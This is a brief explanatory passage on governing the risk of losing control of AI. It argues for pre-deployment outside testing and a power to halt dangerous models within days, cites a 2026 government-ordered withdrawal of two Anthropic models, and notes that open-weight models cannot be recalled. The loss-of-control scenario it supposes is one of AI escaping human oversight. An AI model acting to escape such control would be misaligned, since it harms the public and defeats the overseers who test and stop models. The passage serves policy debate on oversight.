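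If people lost control of AI suddenly, good evidence of the danger might arrive only with the disaster, so governments would have to act on test results instead of waiting for deaths. Outside testers would need access to models while companies were still developing them. Someone would also need the power to stop a dangerous model within days. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which showed that it could do this to models on a company's own computers. It could not do the same to an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and keep. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most capable models. If so, restricting the most capable models would delay public access to similar AI by only a few months, and hospitals, power companies and governments would have to strengthen their defences in that time.
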